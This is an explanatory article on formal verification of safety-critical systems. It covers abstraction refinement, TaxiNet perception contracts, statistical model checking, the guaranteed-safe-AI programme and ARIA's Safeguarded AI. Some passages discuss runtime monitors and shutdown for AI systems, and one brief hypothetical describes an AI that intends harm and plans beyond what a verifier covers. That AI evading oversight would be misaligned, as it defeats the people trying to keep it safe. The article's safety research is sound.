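An abstraction includes every behaviour of the original and possibly more, so a safety property that holds for the abstraction also holds for the original. The assumption in an assume-guarantee proof is an abstraction of M₂ at the interface, and checking premise 2 verifies this. The drawback is that an abstraction can produce spurious counterexamples, which are violations that rely on added behaviour the real system cannot produce.

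A modeller can also simplify by omitting behaviours, for instance by assuming that a sensor never fails. This speeds up the check, and any violation it finds is still real if the system can actually produce the remaining behaviours. But a proof covers only those remaining behaviours. A spurious counterexample gives engineers a reason to look for its cause, but nothing prompts them to look for a missing behaviour.

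Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel, in *Finding Environment Guarantees* (2007), found such a gap in a published model of TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that larger US airliners must carry. TCAS tracks neighbouring aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when one is a threat. The model contained one aircraft with the system and one neighbour, and all the properties supplied with it held. Chechik and colleagues deleted the rules for the equipped aircraft, which left its variables free to change in any way at any time, and then checked four properties. Three still held, including the property that the aircraft never switches straight from a faster climb to a faster descent, which an aircraft behaving at random should not satisfy.

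Two of the three properties held because the neighbour's rules were setting the advice to the pilot. Chechik and colleagues concluded that the modeller had simplified away much of the logic that chooses the manoeuvre. The third held because the situation it covers could not arise in the model. The proofs were valid, but they did not depend on the collision-avoidance logic. Each recheck took about four seconds, compared with 20 to 28 seconds on the full model. The test exposes a faulty environment model only when that model settles the property by itself.

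The same model had once contained an error of the opposite kind, which led the checker to report a violation. Inspecting the counterexample showed that the error was in the model of the environment, which the modellers then corrected. The missing logic had not led the checker to report a violation.

### A braking car on a grid

A model of a car approaching another vehicle might have four continuous variables: the gap between them, the car's speed, the other vehicle's speed, and how quickly the brakes slow the car. Each variable has infinitely many possible values, so a common way to make the search finite is to divide each variable's range into cells and treat all the states in a cell as one.

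With four variables, a grid of ten cells per variable has 10⁴ cells, and a grid of a hundred per variable has 10⁸. Halving the cell size in every direction multiplies the count by 2⁴ = 16. A checker that processes a million cells per second takes a hundredth of a second on the coarse grid and under two minutes on the finer one. A grid of a thousand cells per variable would take it about eleven and a half days. Adding a pedestrian's position and speed while keeping a hundred cells per variable would take just as long, because six variables also give 10¹² cells.

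To make the grid an abstraction, the checker allows a step from one cell to another whenever any state in the first can reach any state in the second. This is safe but can raise false alarms. Suppose the other vehicle is standing still 75 m ahead, and the car brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s. It needs 40 m to stop, so it has 35 m to spare. Now cut the gap, up to 100 m, into 10 m cells, and the speed, up to 50 m/s, into 5 m/s cells. The car starts in the cell with gaps of 70–80 m and speeds of 20–25 m/s. Even the worst state there needs only 62.5 m to stop, so no car that starts in this cell can crash. The checker nevertheless finds a collision:

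| Seconds | Real car's gap | Smallest gap reachable from the previous cell | Cell the checker records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 m | | 70–80 m |
| 1 | 57.5 m | 47.5 m | 40–50 m |
| 2 | 45 m | 22.5 m | 20–30 m |
| 3 | 37.5 m | 7.5 m | 0–10 m |
| 4 | 35 m (stopped) | below 0 | collision |

After one second, the worst car in the starting cell still has a gap of 47.5 m. The checker records only that the gap is between 40 and 50 m, so its next step starts from 40 m. Over three seconds, this rounding takes 17.5 m off the computed gap, a distance that no car actually travels.

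The same grid can also miss a crash if the model follows only the centre of each cell, which leaves a single run to check from each starting cell. A car 52 m from the other vehicle at 24 m/s needs 57.6 m to stop, so it will crash. The model starts the car at the cell's centre, 55 m away at 22.5 m/s, and moves it to the nearest centre after each second. The simulated car stops with 14 m to spare.

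### Searching for just enough detail

A uniform grid with a hundred cells per variable removes the false alarm. It also spends detail on places where the car is in no danger. Edmund Clarke, Orna Grumberg and three colleagues introduced a way to add detail only where the proof needs it in 2000, under the name counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It is a loop:

1. Check a coarse abstraction. If it has no violation, the original model is safe and the loop ends.
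2. If it has one, replay the violating run on the original model. If the run is possible there, the fault is real and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, find the abstract state where the replay gets stuck. That state lumps together states that the run can reach but cannot continue from, and states that could continue but that the run never reaches. Split it to separate them, and check again.

For the braking car, the replay cannot continue after one second. A car from the starting cell can reach only the part of the 40–50 m cell above 47.5 m, and another second of braking from there leaves it more than 30 m away. Only cars in the part below 47.5 m could get closer than 30 m, so the loop splits the cell at 47.5 m.

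The next check finds another false collision, in which the rounding happens later, in the 10–20 m cell. The loop splits that cell at 17.5 m, and the third check finds no collision. The proof covers every car that starts in the original cell. The grid over the two variables that change has grown from 100 cells to 102, while a uniform grid with a hundred intervals per variable would have 10,000.

Bobaru and colleagues used the same loop to find assumptions. How much work it saves depends on how much of the model's detail the property needs. If the property depends on every distinction in a finite model, as with the stored word, the loop keeps splitting states until it has rebuilt the full model. By then it has done more work than a single check of the whole system would have taken, because every earlier round was extra.

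With continuous variables, the loop has no finite full model to end at, and the detail it needs depends on the safety margin. If the worst car had only 10 cm to spare, rounding once a second for five seconds could use up that margin unless the gap cells were less than 2 cm wide, so covering 100 m would take over 5,000 cells. A uniform grid with 5,000 cells for each of the four variables has 625 trillion cells. For models that mix discrete modes with continuous motion, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a given state is reachable, so the loop may never end.

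Refinement also compares the abstraction only with the original model, not with real roads. On a wet surface the brakes might manage only 2.5 m/s², and the car that started 75 m away would need 80 m to stop. The proof with 102 cells is still correct for its model, which has no wet roads. The checker will report this collision, which can really happen, only if the modeller thinks of rain and lets the braking rate be anything from 2.5 to 5 m/s².

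### Three things to write down

Formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a specification of the property. Chip designers start with most of this, since the circuit description is already a precise model and the environment is usually another circuit. All three are harder to write for a system with learned components, such as automatic emergency braking that uses a neural network to spot obstacles in camera images.

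The system is hard to model because the network's input is so large. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256^1,800,000 possible values, a number with more than four million digits, which is far too many to cover with a grid. Some systems also keep learning after deployment, so a proof about an earlier version of the network may not hold for the current one.

Verifiers traditionally let the environment do anything within broad limits. This is a safe abstraction, but it tends to fail in traffic, because if other drivers can do anything, one of them can always hit the car and every check reports an accident. Limiting drivers to plausible behaviour removes the false alarms, but the model may then omit something that a real driver does. A compromise is to use probabilities where data supports them and free choice elsewhere, which makes the result depend on the probabilities. The boundary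 between the system and its environment is also unclear, because sensors pick up only part of what is on the road and the designers don't know every variable that matters.

A pedestrian detector is hard to specify because nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian. Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues advocate specifying the whole system instead. A rule such as "keep a minimum distance from every object" can be stated precisely even if correct object detection can't, and designers can derive the detector's requirements from it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) endorses this approach, but notes that the verifier then has to do "compositional verification without compositional specifications". In assume-guarantee terms, a detector without a specification offers no guarantee, so the components that use its output have no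 assumption to rely on.

Whole-system rules are harder to find for a general-purpose assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many different facts about the person and the world, so a robust version of the rule needs a very detailed model of the environment. A measurable proxy for harm is easier to check, but a system that optimises strongly can satisfy the proxy and still cause harm.

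### Can a proof cover the physical world?

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Seshia, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, nevertheless argue that safety-critical AI should carry quantitative guarantees. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts that correspond closely to the three inputs. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can audit. They ask that the world model include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate these effects, so that the abstraction may add behaviours but never omits any.

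"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, where assumptions about the world are only implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. At level 1 the model is a trained black-box simulator. At level 3 human experts have fully audited it, and at level 4 someone has proved that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. One system can combine levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it. The paper also acknowledges that a more abstract model can make verification easier but predictions less accurate.

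Critics reply that proofs apply to symbols, and that for most serious threats nobody can turn the relevant part of the world into symbols. They point to the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal tools to prove that it was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover the descent itself or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by the critics' figures software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Similarly, makers of self-driving cars use formal methods on parts of the software, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

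The critics' best example is from biology. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would have to predict its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell, while a body has some 36 trillion cells. The verifier would also need data on the body's starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics could not settle whether a molecule is toxic without data about human cells. They suggest inferring the missing facts from observation, with conservative allowances for uncertainty. The guarantee would then depend on how good those inferences are.

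How much this objection damages the programme depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences, the proof covers the machine's screening and control and doesn't need a model of the body. But they also propose a system that keeps a sequence's risk of any harmful application below a set bound, which uses a world model relating molecular structure to disease. The critics' argument is convincing against this second proposal but mostly doesn't apply to the first. The narrower proof is the feasible one, but it doesn't protect against harmful sequences that aren't on the list.

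Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the general objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99.9% over a thousand steps but only 37% over a million, which a controller making ten decisions a second reaches in about 28 hours. The value of ε has to come from evidence outside the proof, and for rare events that evidence is scarce.

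They also argue that the worst loss-of-control scenarios assume an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, it must be possible to build a sufficiently accurate model. But an AI that intends harm needs to predict the consequences of only one plan, while a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's predictive ability may also be in a network that no human can read. The resulting model would then be at level 1, which the programme itself regards as too weak.

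The most general defence of world models is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. This is true, and it is an advantage over a test suite whose assumptions nobody has written down. But an explicit assumption can still be false, so the argument supports the practice of modelling more than the strength of the guarantees.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors that watch, while the system runs, for signs that the world model is wrong. If a monitor finds one, it disables the AI, and a simpler, trustworthy backup controller brings the system to a safe state. On the wet road, a monitor that measures how hard the car is braking would notice the poor grip only after braking had begun, when the car needs 80 m to stop and has only 75 m. The monitor has to estimate grip earlier and slow the car before any obstacle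 appears. Dalrymple and colleagues do ask for monitors that act predictively, but a proof must then also assume that the monitor's forecast is correct.

Verifying a system over shorter periods also helps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. The proof then covers a shorter period, so less uncertainty accumulates.

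### Where the programme stands in 2026

The largest practical test is Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director, and is now a technical adviser. Nora Ammann, the current director, recounts in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the programme originally aimed, in early 2024, to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. This would build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

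In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained why ARIA had cancelled a planned round of funding for specialised machine learning. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the capabilities the programme needed would soon arrive by default. ARIA moved the £18m set aside for that work to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write models and proofs. It then dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and turned to cybersecurity.

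According to ARIA's public programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that call had been meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. Its premise was that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, and the pace of progress had proved this wrong. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple also cited the much faster feedback in information technology. These reasons do not include models of physical systems proving too hard to build, so the change of plan is not evidence for the critics.

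The programme's demonstrations move to software, where model fidelity is least of a problem. A proof about a program concerns the same text that a compiler turns into the running code, so the remaining assumptions are mostly about the compiler, the hardware and the attacker's abilities. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. She also notes that the effort of writing such proofs has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and the programme is betting that AI can change this. Making proofs easier to write would reduce the effort of checking, but it would not make a model of the world more accurate.

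Ammann still wants to extend verification to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and she describes the guarantees there modestly. A planning tool might offer recommendations with checkable guarantees "relative to a formal model". She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. She suggests that verification of scientific models of climate or epidemics may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Critics have asked how someone who receives a proof can know that it describes the system in front of them, and she lists this problem as unsolved.

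ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22m. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the funding call, *ARIA*, lists 31 October 2026 as the next deadline for proposals and funding of £2.5m to £3.5m per team. The cyber-physical projects already under way will run to their scheduled end. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the process, and it is now developing tools with industrial partners. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has not yet decided whether to open another call before then.

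## Neural networks as components

Boeing has developed an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. An onboard camera takes a picture, a neural network named TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position from it, and a controller turns the aircraft left, right or not at all. This cycle repeats as the aircraft moves. An engineer can describe the controller as a small state machine, and a simplified model of the aircraft's motion is not much larger, but no such description exists for TaxiNet because it is a learned component.

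The network has 24 layers and takes a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels, which is 216,000 numbers. It returns the distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between the aircraft and the line. The verifier has to show that the aircraft never strays more than 8 m from the line and never points more than 35 degrees away from it.

### Which pictures the contract covers

A proof by parts can treat the controller and the aircraft's movement as one component, M₁, and the camera and TaxiNet as another, M₂. An obvious contract for M₂ is that its estimate of the aircraft's position is always close to the true position. This is easier to state than a contract for a pedestrian detector because position can be measured.

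It is hard to guarantee that a network will always estimate an aircraft's position accurately from camera pictures, because the same spot on the taxiway looks different at noon, at dusk, in rain and after another aircraft has left skid marks. No network can satisfy a contract that covers every possible picture, since a picture of thick fog contains no information about position. A contract that covers only the pictures in a data set does not apply to new ones. A contract between these extremes has to specify which pictures the camera can produce at each position, and nobody knows how to do that precisely.

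Even with such a statement, the proof would be hard. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Once the verifier fixes which of the two each unit does, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. A 2017 proof showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Tools have improved, and an annual competition compares them on shared problems, many of which involve checking whether a network's answer stays the same when an input changes slightly. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) still judged in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that network verification in general works only for networks of modest size.

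### Modelling the camera

Some researchers add a model of the camera and verify it together with the network. If the scene is simple, such as painted lines on flat ground, geometry determines what each pixel looks like from each position. The camera model and the network then form one function that maps a position to the network's estimate, so the verifier can search over positions, which have only a few dimensions, instead of images, which have 216,000. The proof applies to the actual network, but only for images the camera model can produce, and a purely geometric model leaves out glare and dirt on the lens.

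For more realistic scenes, the camera model can be a neural network that generates images from a position and a few extra numbers that vary the appearance. The verifier must then search two networks, and there is no guarantee that the generator can produce every image the real camera might take. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) note that one approach of this kind has no soundness proof. They also say that proofs of the full cycle exist for systems whose sensors return a few numbers, but become intractable for systems that use images.

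### What the controller needs from the network

By 2018, researchers were proposing to put contracts around neural networks so that a designer could reason about the rest of the system without analyzing the network's internals, but someone still had to write the contracts. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives one for TaxiNet automatically by computing the weakest assumption under which the controller and the aircraft stay safe.

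The researchers first assumed perfect perception and found no violations, so any remaining danger comes from wrong estimates. They then allowed any estimate and applied the 2002 construction for weakest assumptions, with one change. The perception component, M₂, can choose its estimates, but it can only read the aircraft's true position and cannot block updates to it, so the assumption must rule out a harmful estimate before the aircraft moves.

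The coarsest version of the model divides the taxiway into three bands (left, centre and right) and the heading into three ranges, which makes nine possible readings. Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing right. It has to turn left immediately, because any other command takes it off the taxiway or past 35 degrees. Three of the nine readings make the controller turn left:

- right-hand band, pointing right (the true position)
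- right-hand band, pointing straight ahead
- centre band, pointing right

The derived contract accepts these three and excludes the other six. It requires the estimate to make the controller do something safe, rather than requiring the estimate to be correct. This requirement is weaker and can be stated exactly. Boeing's engineers have used such rules to help determine what to require of the network.

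The assumptions also turned out to be small. These are the sizes when the assumption mentions only the estimates:

| Bands across the taxiway | Possible readings | States of M₁ | States of the assumption | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

M₁ grows with the square of the number of bands, while the assumption always has two fewer states than there are readings. The assumption has one state for each position the modelled aircraft can reach, and two combinations of band and heading are unreachable. In this model the same commands always lead to the same position, and the estimates determine the commands, so the assumption can track the aircraft's position from the estimates alone.

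Wind and wet ground would soon move a real aircraft away from the position the assumption tracks. If the model let each command lead to several positions, the assumption would have to exclude any estimate that was unsafe in one of them. With enough drift, no estimate would be safe in all of them, and no assumption about the estimates alone could work. Păsăreanu and colleagues allow for this possibility in general. The small assumption for TaxiNet therefore depends partly on the low fidelity of the aircraft model.

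Premise 1 of the proof holds by construction. Premise 2, that the camera and TaxiNet satisfy the assumption, remains unproved. In a 2023 talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu called proving it "difficult (impossible?)" because of the size of such networks and the number of conditions to model. Her group instead uses the assumption as a monitor that runs alongside the network. If the estimates leave the allowed sequences, the system switches to a fail-safe state, for example by handing control to the pilot.

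A monitor that stops the system whenever the assumption fails gives a guarantee without any proof about the network, however large the network is. The guarantee relies on the model of the aircraft and on the fail-safe state being safe, which is easier to arrange on a taxiway than in the air. The stops also interrupt service. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated the probability of a stop from the network's measured error rates, and for both versions of the network they tried, it approached 1 as the journey got longer.

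### Replacing the network with its error rates

The monitor treats the network as if it might return anything. In practice TaxiNet is right more often than not, and a verifier can use that by replacing the camera and the network with a table of how often each reading occurs at each true position. In their closed-loop analysis, Păsăreanu and colleagues built the table from 11,108 labelled pictures that Boeing supplied. These are the counts for the heading:

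| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Of the 7,035 pictures taken while the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network read 4,748 correctly, so the model gives a correct reading there with probability 0.675. A similar table covers the distance from the centre line, in five bands. The two tables, the controller and the aircraft's movement together form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. PRISM, a model checker for such systems, computed the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. The size of the tables depends on the number of possible readings, not the size of the network, so the method would work just as well for a network a thousand times larger.

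The group also added a guard that tries to catch bad readings. Standard checks did not suit TaxiNet, partly because it outputs numbers instead of labels and partly because the group had no access to its training data. Instead, they extracted rules that describe which values inside the network tend to accompany large errors. About 82% of the pictures pass the guard. On those, the network's accuracy is 76% for the heading and 66% for the distance, compared with 70% and 62% on all pictures. If a picture fails, the system takes another, and it gives up after a set number of failures in a row.

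In a version of the model that allows ten attempts, each attempt fails with probability 0.179, so the probability of giving up after ten failures is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But the model treats the attempts as independent. If the first picture fails the guard because of a dirty lens, the next nine will probably fail too.

The analysis assumes that the pictures are representative of those in operation, and that conditions do not change. Păsăreanu's answer to the worry about unrepresentative data was that the result is an average-case analysis and "the system should be safe at least in this average case!" This is a reasonable minimum requirement, but the average can hide a lot. Watson and colleagues split the same kind of data into bright and dark pictures, and found that TaxiNet's accuracy on the heading was 91% in bright light and 54% in the dark. They made a separate table for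 each, and computed the probability of an error over two stretches of 20 steps, for an aircraft that is at least 90% likely to start on the centre line and pointing straight:

| Lighting in the two stretches | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| One table for all pictures | 0.307 |

The single table overstates the danger in daylight by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half. In effect, it picks the lighting at random at every step, although lighting barely changes from one picture to the next. Splitting the table by lighting corrects this for one variable, but someone had to identify that variable first. Rain, skid marks and a tilted camera would each need their own data. Watson and colleagues also advise taking the probabilities "with a grain of salt", because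 the models of the aircraft are so abstract.

### Guarantees that wear out

Errors at each step compound over a journey, as uncertainty in a world model does. Suppose a perception network gives an acceptable estimate with probability 0.99 at each step, and one bad estimate is enough to cause an accident. If the errors are independent, the probability of 100 acceptable estimates in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

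Without independence, the verifier can fall back on the union bound, under which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. For 100 steps that each fail with probability 0.01, that sum is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. For example, if there are 100 equally likely journeys, and the first fails only at step 1, the second only at step 2, and so on, then each step succeeds in 99 of the 100 journeys but every journey contains a failure. If all the failures instead fell in a single journey, 99% of journeys would be safe.

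| Success per step | 100 independent steps | Union bound for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.905 | 0.90 |
| 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.99 |

The two methods give nearly the same result when failures are rare enough, so independence matters less for a very reliable component than for an unreliable one, where it determines whether there is any guarantee.

Watson and colleagues get the better formula from an assume-guarantee argument over time. They treat each stretch of 20 steps as a component that starts where the previous one ended. The condition φ describes how likely the aircraft is to be in each position at the start of a stretch. They show that if φ holds at the start, the probability of an error during the stretch is at most ε, and if no error occurs, φ holds again at the end. The probability of an error over *k* stretches is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The errors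 in different stretches do not have to be independent, because ε bounds the risk of each stretch given that no error occurred in the earlier ones.

For bright light, they proved this with ε = 0.01, which bounds the risk at under 10% for ten stretches and 63% for a hundred (2,000 steps). When light and dark can alternate in any order, the smallest ε they report is 0.306, and the bound reaches 77% after four stretches. The bounds are deliberately cautious, and the true risk is lower.

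They also tested a simulated model race car that uses laser distance readings, on tracks made of straights, left turns and right turns. The error bound was zero for any length of track with only straights, 0.13 per segment with right turns added, and 0.74 with left turns as well, which is useless for any real track. They traced the problem to left turns by separately analysing fixed tracks, so designers would know where to improve the car. Splitting by scenario also saved computation. Preparing the summaries of bright and dark stretches took 80 seconds, and the tool could then combine them into a sequence of any length with almost no further computation, while PRISM took 482 seconds to analyse a single sequence of 64 bright stretches.

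The rule still assumes a form of independence within the Markov chain. Each reading depends only on the current position and lighting, so a misreading caused by glare at one step does not make the same misreading more likely at the next. If such errors do persist, ε is wrong, and the calculation does not reveal the error.

### How much testing a small probability needs

The error tables come from counting, which gives little information about rare events. If a component fails with probability *p*, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Claiming with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000 requires this probability to be at most 0.05 when *p* is 1 in 10,000. This takes 29,956 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the required number rises to about 47,000.

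At a failure rate of one in 10,000 per step, a system has about a 99% chance of completing 100 steps safely. To show that rate for each of the 15 combinations of band and heading in the TaxiNet model, a verifier would need about 450,000 pictures, or about 900,000 to cover both bright and dark conditions. Boeing's data set had 11,108.

None of the 2,101 pictures taken while the aircraft pointed left led to a reading of "right", so the heading table has a zero for that mistake and the Markov chain treats it as impossible. The count only supports a rate below about 1 in 700 with 95% confidence. If the network made this mistake while also placing the aircraft on the centre line, the controller would turn the aircraft further left, which is an immediate violation in the model.

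Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the safety of the whole cycle, which account for the limited data. But they left out transitions that never occurred in the data, and the computation could not go beyond four steps within the two-hour limit.

### Combining tests with proofs

If testing takes that much work, it makes sense to test only what nobody can prove. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this. The user splits a system into components and writes an assume-guarantee contract for each. The evidence for a contract can be a set of simulations, a computer-checked proof, or an assumption that the user justifies separately, such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool then combines the contracts into one for the whole system and prints the argument with the evidence for each step.

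The case study is automatic emergency braking with three distance sensors. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is reliable if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is reliable if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings, so if two of them are accurate to within 10 cm, the median is too. When the car ahead is wide and the weather is clear, the accuracy of the median follows from the manufacturers' guarantees and a short proof. These conditions hold in 35% of cases, and simulation only has to cover the rest.

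The tool gave these lower bounds on the probability that the car always stays more than 5 m behind the one ahead, with 99.8% confidence:

| Time spent on simulation | Testing perception in all conditions | Using the sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 27.87% | 49.12% |
| 15 minutes | 82.62% | 93.27% |
| 1 hour | 90.49% | 93.10% |
| 8 hours | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The final figure comes from the union bound. The tests and proofs show that the distance estimate is accurate with probability at least 95.59%, and the user assumes that the brakes work as specified with probability at least 99%. The failure probabilities add up to at most 5.41%, leaving at least 94.59%. Each of the two claims has 99.9% confidence, and the tool multiplies these to get 99.8%, which assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. The control software contributes no failures, because a proof shows that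 it always brakes when the measured distance is too short.

The division into parts may not explain all of the gain. Both analyses estimate the reliability of the distance estimate over the same range of conditions. After eight hours, the version that tested all conditions had 220 failures in 3,594 valid simulations, or 6.1%. The version that used the proof had 197 failures in 5,519 cases, or 3.6%, counting the cases the proof covered as successes. This difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it accounts for about 2.5 of the 3 percentage points gained. It may be because the simulated radar and laser sometimes fall short of their guaranteed accuracy even in good conditions. In that case, the assumed guarantees would be false in the simulator, and the higher reliability figure would be partly an artefact.

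The case study also contains no neural network. The simulated camera adds a little random noise to the true distance, which is much simpler than how a trained network behaves. The guarantee covers simulated driving at up to 5.4 m/s, about the speed of a bicycle, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. A failure rate of up to 5% would also be unacceptable on a road. To justify a rate of 1 in 10,000, the system would have to pass 30,000 valid simulations without a failure, which would take about 67 hours at the pace of these experiments. The tool's more lasting contribution is probably the argument it prints, which shows a regulator which parts rest on proof, on tests and on trust.

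### Reusing simulations

Every new route normally needs its own simulations, even if it consists of familiar pieces. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) simulates the pieces separately and combines the results. Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a system satisfies a property by running it many times and counting how often the property holds. The pieces are a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve, and the driver is a neural network that comes with the simulator.

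Two kinds of information have to pass from one piece to the next, and one is the state of the property. For the rule "no more than one near-stop", the state is the number of near-stops so far, so a car that has nearly stopped once on the straight enters the intersection with a count of one. The method runs every recorded simulation from each possible starting count, so it can look up what happens next.

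The other is the state of the car. The intersection simulations start cars at positions and speeds that the researchers chose, while cars that arrive from the straight may be faster or further to one side. The method corrects for this by weighting the simulations. If cars leave the straight at a certain speed twice as often as the intersection simulations start at that speed, those simulations count double. This works only if the two ranges overlap, because weighting cannot account for starting states that nobody simulated.

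Pomalapally and colleagues tested four properties on each of seven routes. With 1,000 simulations of each piece, the combined estimates differed from those of 1,000 full-route simulations by 0.04 on average. The largest gap was 0.116, for the property that the car at some point makes a sustained sharp turn, on a route that visits the curve, the intersection and the roundabout in random order. The combined estimate was 0.43, and the full-route estimate was 0.31. The researchers attribute the gap to a poor match between the states in which one piece ends and those in which the next begins.

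With 1,000 independent runs of a full route, a standard inequality gives the estimated probability a margin of error of about 0.043 at 95% confidence. The combined estimate has no such margin because its weights are also estimates, which become exact only as the number of simulations grows without limit. It is therefore weaker evidence than ScenicProver's lower bounds and much weaker than a proof, but it may be accurate enough to compare two versions of a controller.

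The combined method's savings depend on reuse. In 15 minutes, with the pieces running in parallel, it produced on average 14.6 times as many simulations as full-route testing. Its estimates were also closer to their final values, with a mean deviation of 0.029 against 0.039. But each method's final value was its own estimate from the longer experiment, so this comparison would not reveal a consistent error in the combined method. When the four pieces had to share the 15 minutes, its mean deviation was 0.038, about the same as the 0.039 for full-route testing. Its advantage then is that the same simulations can be used for every route made from those pieces, while full-route testing has to start again for each one.

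The method also requires that the driver's next action depend only on the current state. A driver that remembers what happened on the straight could behave differently at the intersection even if it arrived at the same place at the same speed, and simulations that start at the intersection would never show this difference.

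## Systems of language-model agents

Reusing simulations only works if the driver acts on the current state alone, whereas a language-model agent acts on everything it has read. This agent is a program built around a neural network trained to continue text. At each step, the network reads the record of the task so far and writes what to do next, which may be a message or a tool call, such as a database search or a payment. The program adds the tool's output to the record before the next step. Developers also connect several agents, which divide up a task and write to each other.

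### An interface made of text

The proofs in earlier sections depend on an interface whose actions we can list, such as the channel's three actions. Tomczak (2024) points out in *Generative AI Systems* that systems built on language models communicate in natural language instead of pre-defined formal protocols. Tomczak also states the basic rule of composition, that one component's outputs must be legal inputs for the next, in form and in meaning. Any text is legal in form, so checking form gives the verifier no information, and there is no formal definition of what is legal in meaning.

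There are also too many possible messages to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ messages of 100 pieces. An assumption could group them, for example into messages that ask for a refund and messages that don't, but then another language model usually has to decide which group each message belongs to.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) models an agent's session as a transition system whose state contains the complete list of past events. Every event lengthens the list, so the agent never returns to an earlier state, and a checker has no finite machine to search. An agent can also repeat anything it has read, like the memory cell that returned its stored word, but the text it repeats has no fixed length.

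This doesn't always make the assumption large. "No refund before an approval" depends on one bit of the history, however long the history is. Such a short assumption is easy to write and to use in premise 1, but premise 2 is difficult because nobody knows how to prove that a language model will keep to the assumption.

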